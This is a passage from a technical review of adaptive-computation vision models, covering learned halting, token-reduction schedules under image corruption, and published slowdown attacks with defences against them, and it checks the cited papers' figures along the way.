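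In one task, PathFinder, the network decides whether two dots lie on the same dashed path. The training paths had 9, 14 or 18 segments, and the harder test paths had 21 or 24. In the other task, the network marks the route through a maze, which counts as solved only if every pixel is right. The network trained on 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 grids. Guessing would score 50 percent on the paths and 0 on the mazes.

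| Network | 21 segments | 24 segments | 19 × 19 maze | 25 × 25 maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-30, fixed depth | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvGRU, learned halting | 82.6% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 46.9% |
| LocRNN, learned halting | 92.9% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 50.0% |

LocRNN, the authors' own design, is modelled on connections in the visual cortex. On PathFinder, it typically stopped after 4 to 6 steps on 9-segment paths and took up to 9 on the harder 24-segment ones. This was within the 12-step limit used to train the networks in this comparison. In the mazes, the number of steps rose with the length of the route.

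The halting rule also matters. A related recurrent network that stopped when its internal state settled scored 50 percent on both sets of longer paths, no better than guessing. The ResNet is a weak baseline because it couldn't learn even the easier problems. These tasks also clearly need more steps as the paths get longer, whereas a foggy photograph is hard because information is missing, and repeating the same layers won't restore it.

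A similar idea now works in large vision-language models. In *AdaLoop*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeat a group of layers in a pretrained image encoder, adjust those layers to the question, and stop when two consecutive answers agree. They trained with up to three repetitions on six kinds of visual puzzle, including counting and mazes. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 2.11 repetitions on easy puzzles, 2.26 on the hardest familiar ones and 2.30 on unfamiliar ones. Because the rule needs at least two answers, these averages imply that about 11 percent of easy puzzles and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones went to a third repetition.

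The model detects difficulty to some extent, but the extra repetitions don't make it robust. Its accuracy was 64.6 percent on familiar kinds of puzzle and 32.4 percent on unfamiliar ones. Running the default version for more than three repetitions reduced accuracy, so the number of steps in training still limits it. The stopping rule doesn't save computation either, because the model has to generate an answer after each repetition, which takes about 2.2 times as much computation as a single pass. Running all three repetitions every time and answering once takes only 1.3 times as much as a single pass.

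### Moving layers away from a corrupted sensor

When a device has several sensors, it can respond to a bad image by relying on another sensor. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ADMN*, describe a network that divides a fixed number of layers among its sensors, giving more to those with better data. An early-exit network would tend to use more layers on a noisy image, because noise lowers its confidence.

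The first version of the paper, from February 2025, gives detailed results for a colour camera and a depth camera, each with its own 12-layer transformer. Training randomly drops layers, and sometimes a sensor's whole transformer, so that the network learns to work with any combination. A small controller then uses reduced copies of both inputs to select the layers to run. It learns partly from labels that give the true amount of noise.

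The table shows the average error in centimetres when locating a toy car on an indoor track. On-or-off noise leaves each sensor either clean or almost useless, while varying noise can leave it anywhere in between.

| Noise | Layers used | ADMN | Layers split equally | Small static network | All 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On or off | 6 | 24.9 | 104.0 | 46.6 | 21.1 |
| On or off | 12 | 21.8 | 27.4 | 48.2 | 21.1 |
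| Varying | 6 | 53.8 | 117.3 | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| Varying | 12 | 36.6 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.6 |

With on-or-off noise, ADMN's error is within 4 centimetres of the complete network's while using a quarter of the layers, which cuts operations by about 75 percent and latency by about 60 percent. Splitting the layers equally between the sensors wastes half of them whenever one sensor fails. With varying noise and only 6 layers, a small static network trained for that size did slightly better than ADMN, although it had no pretrained weights. On a second task, recognising 27 human activities, the small static networks failed to learn. ADMN with 6 layers reached 64.1 percent accuracy on that task under on-or-off noise, compared with 72.5 percent for the complete network.

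ADMN uses the same amount of computation for every input, so bad weather can't slow it down. But these tests used artificial Gaussian noise, the same kind the network and its controller were trained on. The controller might not switch sensors in response to fog or a dirty lens. Testing that would mean freezing the controller and applying corruptions absent from its training to one sensor's data at a time.

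## Testing token reduction on corrupted and unfamiliar images

Dropping or merging tokens can leave accuracy almost unchanged on clean images but lower it noticeably more on damaged ones. In *Later Is Better*, Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026) applied ToMe, which merges the most similar tokens in each layer, to DeiT-S, a small 12-layer transformer, without retraining it. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the unreduced model averaged 39.40 percent accuracy over the 15 corruptions. Merging 2 tokens per layer lowered this average by 0.26 points, merging 8 lowered it by 1.41 and merging 12 lowered it by 2.73. On clean images, merging 8 per layer left accuracy at 79.40 percent, about 0.4 points below DeiT-S's usual 79.8.

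ToMe does the same amount of work on every image, so corruption can make its answers less accurate but can't slow it down, as it can with an early-exit network.

### Removing more tokens in later layers

ToMe normally removes the same number of tokens in every layer, which is called a flat schedule. Cha and colleagues move the removal towards the end of the network with a single exponent g:

r(l) = R × (l / L)^g / Σ_k (k / L)^g

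Here r(l) is the number of tokens removed at layer l, L is the number of layers and R is the total to remove. With g = 0, every layer removes R / L. With g = 2 and 12 layers, the squares of 1 through 12 add up to 650, so layer 6 removes 36/650 of the total and layer 12 removes 144/650. The table shows the two schedules that Cha and colleagues compare, with R set to 96 and 192.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Total |
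|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 96 |
| g = 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 14 | 19 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 23 | 173 |

The formula gives 42 for layer 12. By then only 47 tokens remain, and ToMe can merge at most half of them, so the layer removes 23.

The late schedule removes far more tokens because each late removal saves less computation. ToMe merges tokens partway through a layer, so removing a token at layer l saves about 0.61 of that layer's work on the token, plus all the work of the 12 − l layers that follow. Removing a token at layer 1 therefore saves 11.61 layers of work, while removing one at layer 12 saves 0.61. If one unit is one layer's work on one token, the removals in the table save 587 units under the flat schedule and 612 under the late one.

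Both schedules therefore cut operations by about 26 percent, and the late one never uses more than the flat one. Measured time fell by only 19 percent, from 67.1 ms for a batch of 64 images with the unreduced model to 54.6 ms with either schedule.

### Accuracy at equal computation

| Corruption severity | Flat | Late (g = 2) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.40% | 79.68% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 70.52% | 71.04% | 0.52 |
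| 3 | 59.06% | 59.89% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 37.99% | 39.16% | 1.17 |

At severity 5, the late schedule recovers 1.17 of the 1.41 points (83 percent) that the flat schedule loses. It improves results on all 15 corruptions, with gains ranging from 0.21 points for elastic distortion to 2.45 for impulse noise.

The late schedule's gain is about four times as large at severity 5 as on clean images, mostly because there is more loss to recover. The loss from token reduction grows from roughly 0.4 points on clean images to 1.41 at severity 5, and the late schedule recovers perhaps two thirds of it on clean images and five sixths at severity 5. Cha and colleagues describe the gain as specific to distribution shift because it is so much larger at severity 5, but most of that difference comes from the larger loss.

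The exact shape of the schedule matters little. Removing 2 tokens per layer in the first half of the network and about 30 in the second half gained 1.18 points. DiffRate, which uses labelled clean images to search for the best number of tokens to remove at each layer, also put 57 percent of DeiT-S's removals in the last three layers. In DiffRate's own software, its schedule reached 36.8 percent on the corrupted images, compared with 36.3 for g = 2 and 34.3 for a flat schedule. A builder who already tunes the schedule for clean accuracy may therefore get most of this benefit without using any corrupted images.

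The late schedule also helped four other methods that need no retraining. They include ATS, the sampling method described earlier, and EViT, which keeps the tokens that get the most attention from the class token and fuses the rest into one. The table gives accuracy on DeiT-S at severity 5, where the unreduced model scores 39.40 percent.

| Method | How it reduces tokens | Flat | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
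| ToMe | Merges similar pairs | 37.99% | 39.16% |
| PiToMe | Merges similar pairs | 37.67% | 37.90% |
| ATC | Clusters | 37.55% | 38.65% |
| EViT | Keeps the most attended | 35.98% | 38.50% |
| ATS | Samples | 33.92% | 34.88% |

The method can matter more than the schedule. Switching from ATS to ToMe gains 4 points with the flat schedule, while removing tokens later gains at most 2.5 points with any method.

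Results on real photographs and drawings are less uniform. On ImageNet-A, all five transformers tested gained between 1.2 and 2.6 points. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, the paper's main table lists a gain of 0.67 points for ViT-S, but the other three models gained only 0.07 to 0.31. DeiT-S gained nothing on the sketches and clip art in DomainNet. The late schedule seems to help much more with noisy images than with unfamiliar styles.

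A transformer can also adapt to new conditions while it runs, even without batch normalisation. The existing method Tent adjusts the scaling parameters in the normalisation layers to make predictions on incoming images more confident. It raised ViT-S's accuracy from 38.1 to 48.5 percent with the flat schedule and from 39.5 to 52.0 percent with the late one. About 70 percent of the 3.6-point difference between the schedules with Tent comes from zoom blur and snow, where Tent nearly failed with the flat schedule. With five other adaptation methods, the late schedule added 0.4 to 1.8 points.

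### Why an early removal does more harm

Cha and colleagues propose that an early change does more damage because more layers process it afterwards, and that corruption makes those layers more sensitive. They tested this on 1,024 images with two probes.

The first probe removes 16 tokens at a single layer, then measures the relative change in the model's output scores. With ToMe, the reported figures imply that removing tokens at layer 1 changes the scores by about 19 percent for clean images and 30 percent for noisy ones. Removing them at layer 11 changes the scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent. All five methods showed the same pattern under all four kinds of corruption tested.

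The second probe keeps every token and adds a random disturbance, a tenth of each patch token's length, after one layer. It divides the relative change in the final class token by 0.1. Over the first four layers, this ratio averaged 0.60 on clean images and 0.74 to 0.92 on corrupted ones. Over the last four, it averaged 0.25 on clean images and 0.17 to 0.23 on corrupted ones. Cha and colleagues call the ratio amplification, although values below 1 mean the disturbance shrinks on the way to the output. It shrinks less when it is added after an early layer, especially on corrupted images.

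Merging patch tokens in the last layer can't affect the answer, because the class token has already finished collecting information from them. This doesn't explain the result, though, because the gain was still 1.15 points when Cha and colleagues excluded the last layer from both schedules. Two models that average all their patch tokens instead of using a class token gained 1.22 and 1.28 points.

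The probes are limited as an explanation because they change one layer at a time, while a real schedule removes tokens in many layers, and each removal affects what later layers can merge. They also don't predict which corruptions will benefit most. Per unit of computation saved, removing tokens at layer 1 distorts the output 11 times as much as at layer 11 on clean images and 13 times as much under noise. The advantage of late removal is nearly the same in both conditions, so it explains little of the difference between a gain of 0.28 points and one of 1.17.

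Based on the probes alone, it would also be best to remove nearly all tokens in the last few layers. In practice, the best exponent was about 3 for light reduction and 1.5 for heavy reduction. Cha and colleagues suggest that a layer runs out of similar tokens to merge, but they did not measure this.

Comparing complete schedules gives better evidence. A mirror-image schedule, which removes most tokens early, removed fewer tokens in total than the flat schedule and used slightly more computation. It was still 0.87 points less accurate at the 8-token setting and 2.23 points less accurate at the 12-token setting.

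Corruption also leads ToMe to choose worse pairs to merge. To measure this, Cha and colleagues made the model merge the pairs it would have chosen on the clean version of each image. This recovered 0.80 points with a flat schedule, compared with 1.17 for the late schedule. Both problems contribute to the loss, and choosing better pairs might add to the benefit of removing tokens later.

### Changed answers

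Accuracy can fall only slightly even when many answers change. Over 750,000 corrupted test cases, the unreduced DeiT-S was right 295,479 times. The flat schedule made 25,017 of those right answers wrong but corrected about 14,500 mistakes, for a net accuracy loss of 1.41 percentage points. In total, it changed the model's answer in 19.1 percent of cases. The late schedule made 11,531 right answers wrong, corrected about 9,800 mistakes and changed 10.8 percent of answers. The percentage of answers changed is the consistency risk from the discussion of stopping rules, applied to token reduction.

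In *Prune-and-Merge*, Vatsal, Chahal and colleagues (2026) instead measure the prediction flip rate, the share of images for which a model's answer changes when the image is altered. Their method reduces tokens at three points in an already trained transformer. At each point, it keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the class token, fuses the rest into one, and then merges similar tokens among those it kept.

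The next table gives results for ViT-Base, a larger transformer, on 100 ImageNet classes. The model keeps the given share of tokens at each of the three points, so keeping 25 percent reduces 196 tokens to about 49, then 12, then 3.

| Tokens kept at each point | Accuracy on unaltered images | Flips after rotation | Flips after colour changes | Flips after mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.5% | 4.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
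| 90% | 95.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 70% | 95.2% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 25% | 71.2% | 45.3% | 35.5% | 34.6% |

Vatsal and colleagues conclude that their method keeps predictions stable, which is fair when the model keeps 70 or 90 percent of its tokens. At 50 percent, accuracy falls by only 2 points, but predictions flip twice as often after rotation and more than four times as often after mirroring. At 25 percent, the model is neither accurate nor stable.

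Their second measure, the relative accuracy drop, compares how much accuracy two models keep when the images change:

RAD = (reference model's accuracy on altered images / its accuracy on originals) − (tested model's accuracy on altered images / its accuracy on originals)

If the reference's accuracy falls from 80 to 72 percent, the reference keeps 0.90 of its accuracy. If the tested model's accuracy falls from 75 to 60 percent, it keeps 0.80, so the RAD is 0.10. A positive RAD means the tested model loses a larger share of its accuracy than the reference.

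The sign of the RAD depends on the comparison model. With 25 percent of tokens kept, ViT-Base had a RAD of 0.045 against the unreduced model, which means it was less robust than that model. Its RAD against EViT, another reduced version of the same model, was −0.026, which means it was more robust than EViT.

RAD also doesn't account for a model's initial accuracy. A model that is right on 5 percent of images both before and after the change would look perfectly robust. The flip rate has a similar weakness, because a model that always answers "dog" has a flip rate of zero. Readers therefore need plain accuracy to interpret either measure. The alterations in these tests were also mild, so the results provide little evidence about performance under fog or sensor noise.

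### Why heavy reduction collapses

The sudden failure at 25 percent resembles a pattern that *Why Training-Free Token Reduction Collapses* (Yang, 2026) found in four merging methods, including ToMe and PiToMe. On ViT-Large, which has 24 layers, each method lost 23 to 40 points of accuracy when the number of tokens removed per layer rose from 9 to 11.

Yang explains this as a feedback loop. Each bad merge distorts the tokens, and distorted tokens lead later layers to make more bad merges. If Δ is the accumulated distortion, r is the number of tokens removed per layer and δ is the damage from a bad merge, then

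Δ_(l+1) = Δ_l + (ε₀ + αΔ_l) × r × δ

The term in brackets is the rate of bad merges, which starts at ε₀ and grows with the distortion at a rate set by α. After L layers, the total is

Δ_L = (ε₀ / α) × (β^L − 1), where β = 1 + αrδ

If αδ is 0.01, removing 10 tokens per layer gives β = 1.1, so β^L − 1 is 2.1 after 12 layers and 8.8 after 24. Removing 5 per layer over 24 layers gives 2.2, almost the same as removing 10 per layer over 12. The model therefore predicts that a network twice as deep will fail at about half the removal rate. Yang found roughly this relationship in seven models with 12 to 40 layers.

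The data don't show that feedback causes the collapse, because a simpler cause, running out of tokens, would produce the same relationship. Removing 9 tokens in each of 24 layers would require 216 tokens, but a standard image has only 196. At 11 per layer, the last six or so layers have only a handful of tokens left. In Yang's fit for the existing methods, failure occurs when the number removed per layer reaches about 161 divided by the number of layers, or roughly 161 tokens in total at any depth.

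Yang also describes the failure point as the same on clean and shifted images, but the fitted constant is 161 on clean images and 203 on shifted ones. The difference may arise because Yang defines failure as losing more than 5 points of accuracy, which is a larger share of the total on shifted images, where accuracy is lower.

To test how noise affects the choice of tokens, Yang ranked all pairs of tokens by similarity on clean images and again on noisy versions, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation fell from 0.88 in early layers to 0.27 in deep ones, so late merges are often close to arbitrary. Scores that rate each token separately were somewhat more stable, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.48 in deep layers.

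Yang's own method, CATIS, uses such scores to protect the most important tokens, drop the least important and merge some of the rest. With CATIS and 63 percent less computation, ViT-Large scored 81.0 percent on clean images, compared with 83.6 percent for the full model and 43 to 65 percent for the four existing methods. Protecting tokens mattered most, adding 26 percentage points of accuracy on shifted images in a test near the collapse point of another large model. Combining two scores instead of using one added 4 to 5 points.

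Yang suggests, as a next step, removing more tokens in early layers because similarity rankings are more reliable there. Cha and colleagues tested early removal directly, found that it did worst, and recommend the opposite. Both sets of measurements can be right. Late merges are often poorly chosen, but they do little harm because few layers follow.

However, their tests cover different amounts of reduction. Cha and colleagues compared early and late removal at cuts in computation of up to 37 percent. A 63 percent cut leaves only enough computation to run about four and a half of 12 layers in full, so most tokens have to be removed early under any schedule. The best way to spread removal across layers at that level is still unclear.

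### A gate trained from scratch

All of these methods leave the trained weights unchanged. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) instead train a new model, the Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT), with a gate in every block. Small convolutions first add information to each token from its neighbourhood at three scales. A linear layer then produces two scores for each token, and the block processes the token only if the first score is higher. Other tokens pass through unchanged, and later blocks can still select them, unlike in DynamicViT. Training uses Gumbel noise and a budget loss, as in DynamicViT.

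The number of selected tokens varies between images, and so does the computation. The table gives averages over three training runs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For the "tinted" column, each class had its own colour tint during training and the test images had none, to check whether the model had relied on the tint. The attack column averages results from 12 attacks and one test with random noise.

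| Model | Billion MACs | Clean | Corrupted | Tinted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 4.60 | 80.9% | 56.0% | 53.5% | 26.3% |
| FDT, 30% budget | 2.36 | 80.0% | 54.5% | 51.4% | 40.1% |
| FDT, 50% budget | 3.01 | 81.9% | 57.8% | 56.5% | 33.3% |
| FDT, all tokens | 4.63 | 84.5% | 62.9% | 62.4% | 32.5% |

With a 50 percent budget, FDT uses 34.57 percent fewer MACs than DeiT-S and is more accurate in every column. Akkaya and colleagues report relative gains of 27 percent (7.0 points) against attacks, 6 percent (3.0 points) on the tint test and 3 percent (1.8 points) on corruptions.

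The version of FDT in the last row processes every token and is even more accurate on corrupted images. FDT's gain on these images must therefore come from the other changes to the model, probably the convolutions, and not from dropping tokens. Reducing the budget to 50 percent lowers accuracy by 2.6 points on clean images and 5.1 on corrupted ones. Token reduction again does more harm on corrupted images, even though this model learned to work with missing tokens.

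The convolutions may also help less on a larger dataset. ImageNet-100 has only 130,000 training images, and transformers without convolutions tend to need a lot of data to learn how neighbouring patches relate.

The average also includes corruptions on which FDT did worse than DeiT-S. At severity 5, FDT with a 50 percent budget scored 8 points higher than DeiT-S under JPEG compression and 5 points higher in fog, but 5 points lower under defocus blur and 5 points lower under reduced contrast.

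Reduced contrast may expose a fault in the gate. Akkaya and colleagues divided the test images into three groups by how many tokens the gate selected. On clean images and under most corruptions, accuracy was highest in the group with the fewest tokens, as expected if those images were easy. But under reduced contrast, accuracy was 45 percent in the group with the fewest tokens and 57 percent in the group with the most. The gate may be selecting too few tokens from washed-out images because little in them stands out. The reported MAC counts come from clean images, so a builder would need to measure the computation under each corruption to check this.

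The attack results need more caution. All 12 attacks are standard ones designed to change the label, not which tokens the gate selects or how many. They ran on the model as deployed, where the gate makes a yes-or-no choice about each token. Most attacks follow the gradient, which gives no information about how to alter such a choice, so they may have missed image changes that would make the gate select the wrong tokens.

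One comparison suggests that this happened. With a 20 percent budget, a single-step attack reduced accuracy to 32.0 percent, while a stronger ten-step attack with the same limit on pixel changes left it at 46.7 percent. Against DeiT-S, the ten-step attack did more damage, as expected. A fairer test would send the gradient through the smooth version of the gate used in training and allow more steps.

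### Comparing the results

The four papers measure success against different models. The table shows one comparison with an unreduced model and one with another model for each.

| Work | Weights | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues, late schedule | Unchanged | Same model, all tokens | −0.24 points, corrupted |
| | | Same model, flat schedule | +1.17 points, corrupted |
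| Akkaya and colleagues, 50% budget | Trained from scratch | FDT, all tokens | −5.1 points, corrupted |
| | | DeiT-S, all tokens | +1.8 points, corrupted |
| Vatsal and colleagues, 25% kept | Unchanged | Same model, all tokens | Keeps 4.5 points less of its accuracy |
| | | Same model with EViT | Keeps 2.6 points more of its accuracy |
| Yang, CATIS at a 63% cut | Unchanged | Same model, all tokens | −2.6 points, clean |
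| | | Best of four other methods | About +16 points, clean |

Each reduced model does worse than the same model with all its tokens, but better than the other model it was meant to beat. A claim that token reduction "improves robustness" therefore usually means that one reduced model beats another, or that the architecture also changed. ImageNet-A is an exception, because the late schedule was 0.2 to 1.1 points more accurate than the unreduced model on three of five transformers.

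These results don't show whether learned gates should also remove tokens later. With its usual settings, DynamicViT removes 59 tokens at its first stage, 41 at its second and 29 at its third, the order that did worst in Cha and colleagues' tests. But its layers train with those tokens missing, so they may have learned to compensate. FDT doesn't answer the question either, because it aims for the same share of tokens in every block. A builder could test this by training two versions of DynamicViT that use equal computation, one that removes the most tokens at the first stage and one that removes the most at the last, and comparing them on ImageNet-C.

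## Inputs designed to force extra computation

Akkaya and colleagues tested their model against attacks meant to change its answers. An attacker can instead try to make a model do more work. In a slowdown attack, a small change to an image can leave its label the same but make an adaptive network run layers or process tokens it would otherwise skip. This may drain a battery, increase a cloud bill or delay answers, and monitoring only accuracy might not reveal the cause.

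### What the attacker changes

The network calculates an exit's confidence and a gate's score from the pixels, so small changes to the pixels can shift them. An attacker tries to lower the confidence at every exit of an early-exit network, or to push each gate in a gated network towards keeping its layer, channel or token.

Attacks that only aim for a wrong answer don't reliably slow a network down, because an early exit can give a wrong answer with high confidence. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) ran one such attack on a VGG-16 with early exits. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89 to 10 percent, but it stopped earlier than before. A standard robustness test is therefore poor evidence of whether an attack can slow a network down.

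An attacker can compute a new change for every image, which is a per-image attack, or compute one change and use it on all images, which is a universal attack. A patch is a universal change confined to a small square, usually with no limit on how visible it is. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights, while a black-box attacker has to work from a substitute network or from the system's observable behaviour.

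### Attacks on layers and exits

ILFO (2020), one of the first attacks on adaptive networks, alters each image separately. Its targets included SkipNet, which skips layers. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), ILFO restored up to 100 percent of the operations that an adaptive network had saved.

Hong and colleagues' DeepSloth attack followed the same year and targets early exits. They measure its effect by the network's efficacy, which is roughly the average share of computation saved. An efficacy of 0.77 means that the average image uses about 23 percent of the full model's computation. Efficacy is calculated as the area under a curve showing the share of images that have exited by each point in the computation. The table gives efficacy and accuracy when each pixel can change by at most 3 percent of its range.

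| Network and data | No attack | Per-image attack | One change per class | One change for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77, 88% | 0.01, 13% | 0.47, 35% | 0.62, 65% |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89, 85% | 0.06, 17% | 0.82, 32% | 0.85, 65% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39, 57% | 0.00, 2% | 0.20, 28% | 0.31, 47% |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.64, 55% | 0.06, 7% | 0.41, 21% | 0.58, 46% |

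The per-image attack cut efficacy by 90 to 100 percent. The universal attack was weaker, but it still raised the average computation of the VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from about 23 percent of the full model's to about 38 percent, an increase of roughly two thirds.

These versions of the attack also ruin accuracy, which makes them easier to notice. A variant that favours the correct class lowered the VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about 7 points, to 81 percent, and still removed nearly all the savings (an efficacy of 0.02).

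Black-box attacks did less damage. Images altered to slow an MSDNet lowered the VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, but images altered to slow the VGG-16 barely affected the MSDNet. Images altered to slow a substitute VGG-16, trained on a different dataset (CIFAR-100), also lowered the original VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63. The images made for the MSDNet also affected a SkipNet, which has no exits. Its average computational saving fell from about 50 to 32 percent, so it did 36 percent more work, and its accuracy fell from about 94 to 37 percent.

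GradAuto (2022) extended these attacks to networks that vary their width. ILFO had been unstable on such networks because of how their gates responded to changes in the image. GradAuto adjusts for this and, on average, restored about 100 percent of the operations saved by networks that vary their depth or width.

### Attacks on token gates

In *DeSparsify*, Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024) attacked three token-reduction methods whose computation varies by image: A-ViT, ATS and AdaViT. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 16/255 of its range, about twice Hong and colleagues' limit, and tried to preserve the model's answer. The table gives results for the per-image version of the attack on DeiT-S, with operations in billions. Without token reduction, DeiT-S uses 4.60 billion operations.

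| Method | Operations before and after | Increase in work | Share of savings removed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.57 → 4.60 | 29% | 100% | 92.8% → 91.8% |
| ATS | 3.09 → 4.20 | 36% | 74% | 88.5% → 88.2% |
| AdaViT | 2.25 → 3.27 | 45% | 43% | 83.6% → 82.5% |

The methods rank in opposite orders in the two middle columns. A-ViT lost all its savings, but those savings were the smallest to begin with, so its computation increased least. AdaViT kept more than half its savings and still had the largest increase. The attack removed 74 percent of ATS's savings, which Yehezkel and colleagues incorrectly describe as a 74 percent increase in operations. The accuracies are well above DeiT-S's usual 79.8 percent on ImageNet, so they are useful only for comparing each method before and after the attack.

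Images that originally needed little computation were the easiest to attack. Under ATS, the attack raised the average for these images from 2.7 billion to 4.2 billion operations, but only from 3.3 billion to 3.9 billion for images that originally needed more.

A single change applied to every image removed about 15 to 27 percent of the computation savings. Attacks designed for one method mostly failed against the other two, but a change computed against all three together worked on each.

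SlowFormer (2024) forces extra computation by adding a small square patch to images. Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) compare it with DeSparsify in *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization*. The patch removed 100 percent of the computational savings from A-ViT, 60 percent from ATS and 40 percent from AdaViT, but lowered accuracy by more than 76 points on all three. An attacker can also train the patch to preserve accuracy, but the same small patch must then meet both goals on every image.

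### The ceiling on extra work

A slowdown attack can't make an adaptive network do more than run every part of itself. Let c be the network's normal average cost and h the cost of its gates and exits, both as shares of the original static network's cost. An attack can then multiply the average cost by at most

(1 + h) / c

If the adaptive network normally uses half the static network's computation and its exits add 6 percent, an attack can multiply its computation by at most 1.06 / 0.5 = 2.12. Even then, it uses only 6 percent more than the static network. If the attacker controls one image in ten, average computation per image rises by about 11 percent.

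An attack can raise computation by a larger factor in networks that normally save more. The VGG-16 normally uses about 23 percent of its full computation on CIFAR-10, so an attack could raise its computation at most about 4.3-fold. On Tiny ImageNet it uses about 61 percent, so the limit is about 1.6-fold. EREBA, a black-box attack covered in Gu and colleagues' survey, raised energy use by up to 2,000 percent. If the full model's energy use is the limit, an increase that large is possible only when the original image used about 5 percent of that energy, so it can't be typical of a network that normally saves half its energy.

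Some networks can't reach their maximum computation, even under attack. AdaViT processed no image tokens in blocks 4, 10 and 12 on unaltered images, and the attack couldn't make it use those blocks. Skipping them therefore saves the same amount of computation on every image.

The overhead h has to be in the same unit as the cost, whether that is operations, time or energy. Yehezkel and colleagues measured ATS on an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU:

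| Model and images | Time | Energy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreduced model | 10.9 ms | 3,020 mJ | 277 Mbit |
| ATS, unaltered images | 12.8 ms | 2,663 mJ | 240 Mbit |
| ATS, attacked images | 13.8 ms | 4,595 mJ | 329 Mbit |

ATS was slower than the unreduced model even without an attack. Under attack, it used 52 percent more energy than the unreduced model, although it still performed fewer operations. A-ViT and AdaViT showed almost no change on the hardware because their code only sets dropped tokens to zero and still processes them. For the same reason, their code doesn't save time on ordinary images either.

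Text generators can keep producing output until they reach their configured limit. NMTSloth, an attack on translation systems, raised latency by up to 3,153 percent by altering one character or word fragment.

### When extra work becomes a failure

Doubling a network's work may or may not matter to the system around it. In their survey, Gu and colleagues consider a pipeline in which one stage takes a share f of the total time. If an attack multiplies that stage's time by A, the total time is multiplied by

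1 + f × (A − 1)

Suppose a camera system typically takes 30 ms to process a frame, including 12 ms for the classifier, so f is 0.4. If each frame has a 40 ms deadline, the system misses it when the classifier takes more than 1.83 times as long as usual. A classifier with a ceiling of 2.12 could cause a missed deadline, but one with a ceiling of 1.6 could not.

A carefully tested camera system should already cope with inputs that force extra computation, because some natural images run through the whole network. The danger is greater where the designer planned for the average computation per image, as with a battery-powered device or a shared server.

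In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) study devices that share a cloud server. Each device runs a small network, which takes 1.3 ms per image, and answers if the gap between the network's two highest probabilities is large enough. Otherwise, the device sends the image to a larger network in the cloud, which takes 27.4 ms. On CIFAR-100, devices sent 46.3 percent of unaltered images to the cloud. After an attack that computed a separate change for each image, altering each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, they sent 99.9 percent. The cloud's work per request rose 2.16-fold, close to the maximum of 1 / 0.46 = 2.17 that it would reach if devices sent every image.

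To see how this affects other users, they simulated a cloud server using processing times measured on an A100 GPU. The server can handle 36.5 images per second. Devices receive 50 images per second in total, half of them from the attacker.

Normal load on the cloud: 50 × 0.46 = 23 images per second, or 63 percent of capacity

Load under attack: 25 × 0.46 + 25 × 1 = 36.5 images per second, or 100 percent of capacity

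Devices receive the same number of requests in both cases, but the 99th-percentile latency for honest users' images sent to the cloud rose from 166 to 1,737 ms, a 10.46-fold increase.

The 10.46-fold increase in latency depends largely on the size of the queue. The simulated server holds at most 64 images, and processing 64 images takes 64 × 27.4 ms = 1.75 seconds, almost exactly the latency under attack. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 images raised the factor from about 5 to 20. When the load before the attack was 30 requests per second instead of 50, latency rose only by a factor of 1.6. Changing the timing of arrivals gave factors between 2.26 and 12.8. The simulation also leaves out network delays and uses a single GPU that processes one image at a time, without adding servers when demand rises. The 10.46 figure therefore shows what can happen to a server near its capacity and isn't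 a general estimate of the damage.

The attacker doesn't need full knowledge of the device's network. Changes computed on a substitute network sent 69.4 percent of images to the cloud, and a single change applied to every image sent 78.8 percent. An attacker who could see only whether each image went to the cloud reached 88.5 percent. Nearly half of ordinary images already go to the cloud, so an attacker who can choose which pictures to submit doesn't need to alter them, and training the network to resist altered pixels wouldn't prevent this attack.

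To measure the worst case without creating an attack, a builder can disable the early exits or switch every gate on, then run the system at its expected peak load. If the system still meets its deadlines, a slowdown attack can raise its energy use but can't overload it at that load.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set. Hong and colleagues first trained a VGG-16 on images altered to cause wrong answers, then trained its exits on different kinds of attack. The table gives efficacy and accuracy on CIFAR-10.

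| Attacks used to train the exits | Unaltered images | Slowdown attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 0.77, 89% | 0.01, 13% |
| Wrong answers | 0.61, 72% | 0.33, 70% |
| Slowdowns | 0.74, 72% | 0.44, 67% |
| Both | 0.61, 73% | 0.33, 70% |

Training the exits on images altered to slow the network worked best. The attack then eliminated about 40 percent of the computation that the exits normally save, instead of nearly all of it. But accuracy on unaltered images fell by 17 percentage points, and these exits were more vulnerable to some attacks that cause wrong answers. Training on both kinds of attack did not provide the benefits of both. The accuracies are averages over all test images, so a builder would need to check separately how much accuracy falls on the hardest unaltered images.

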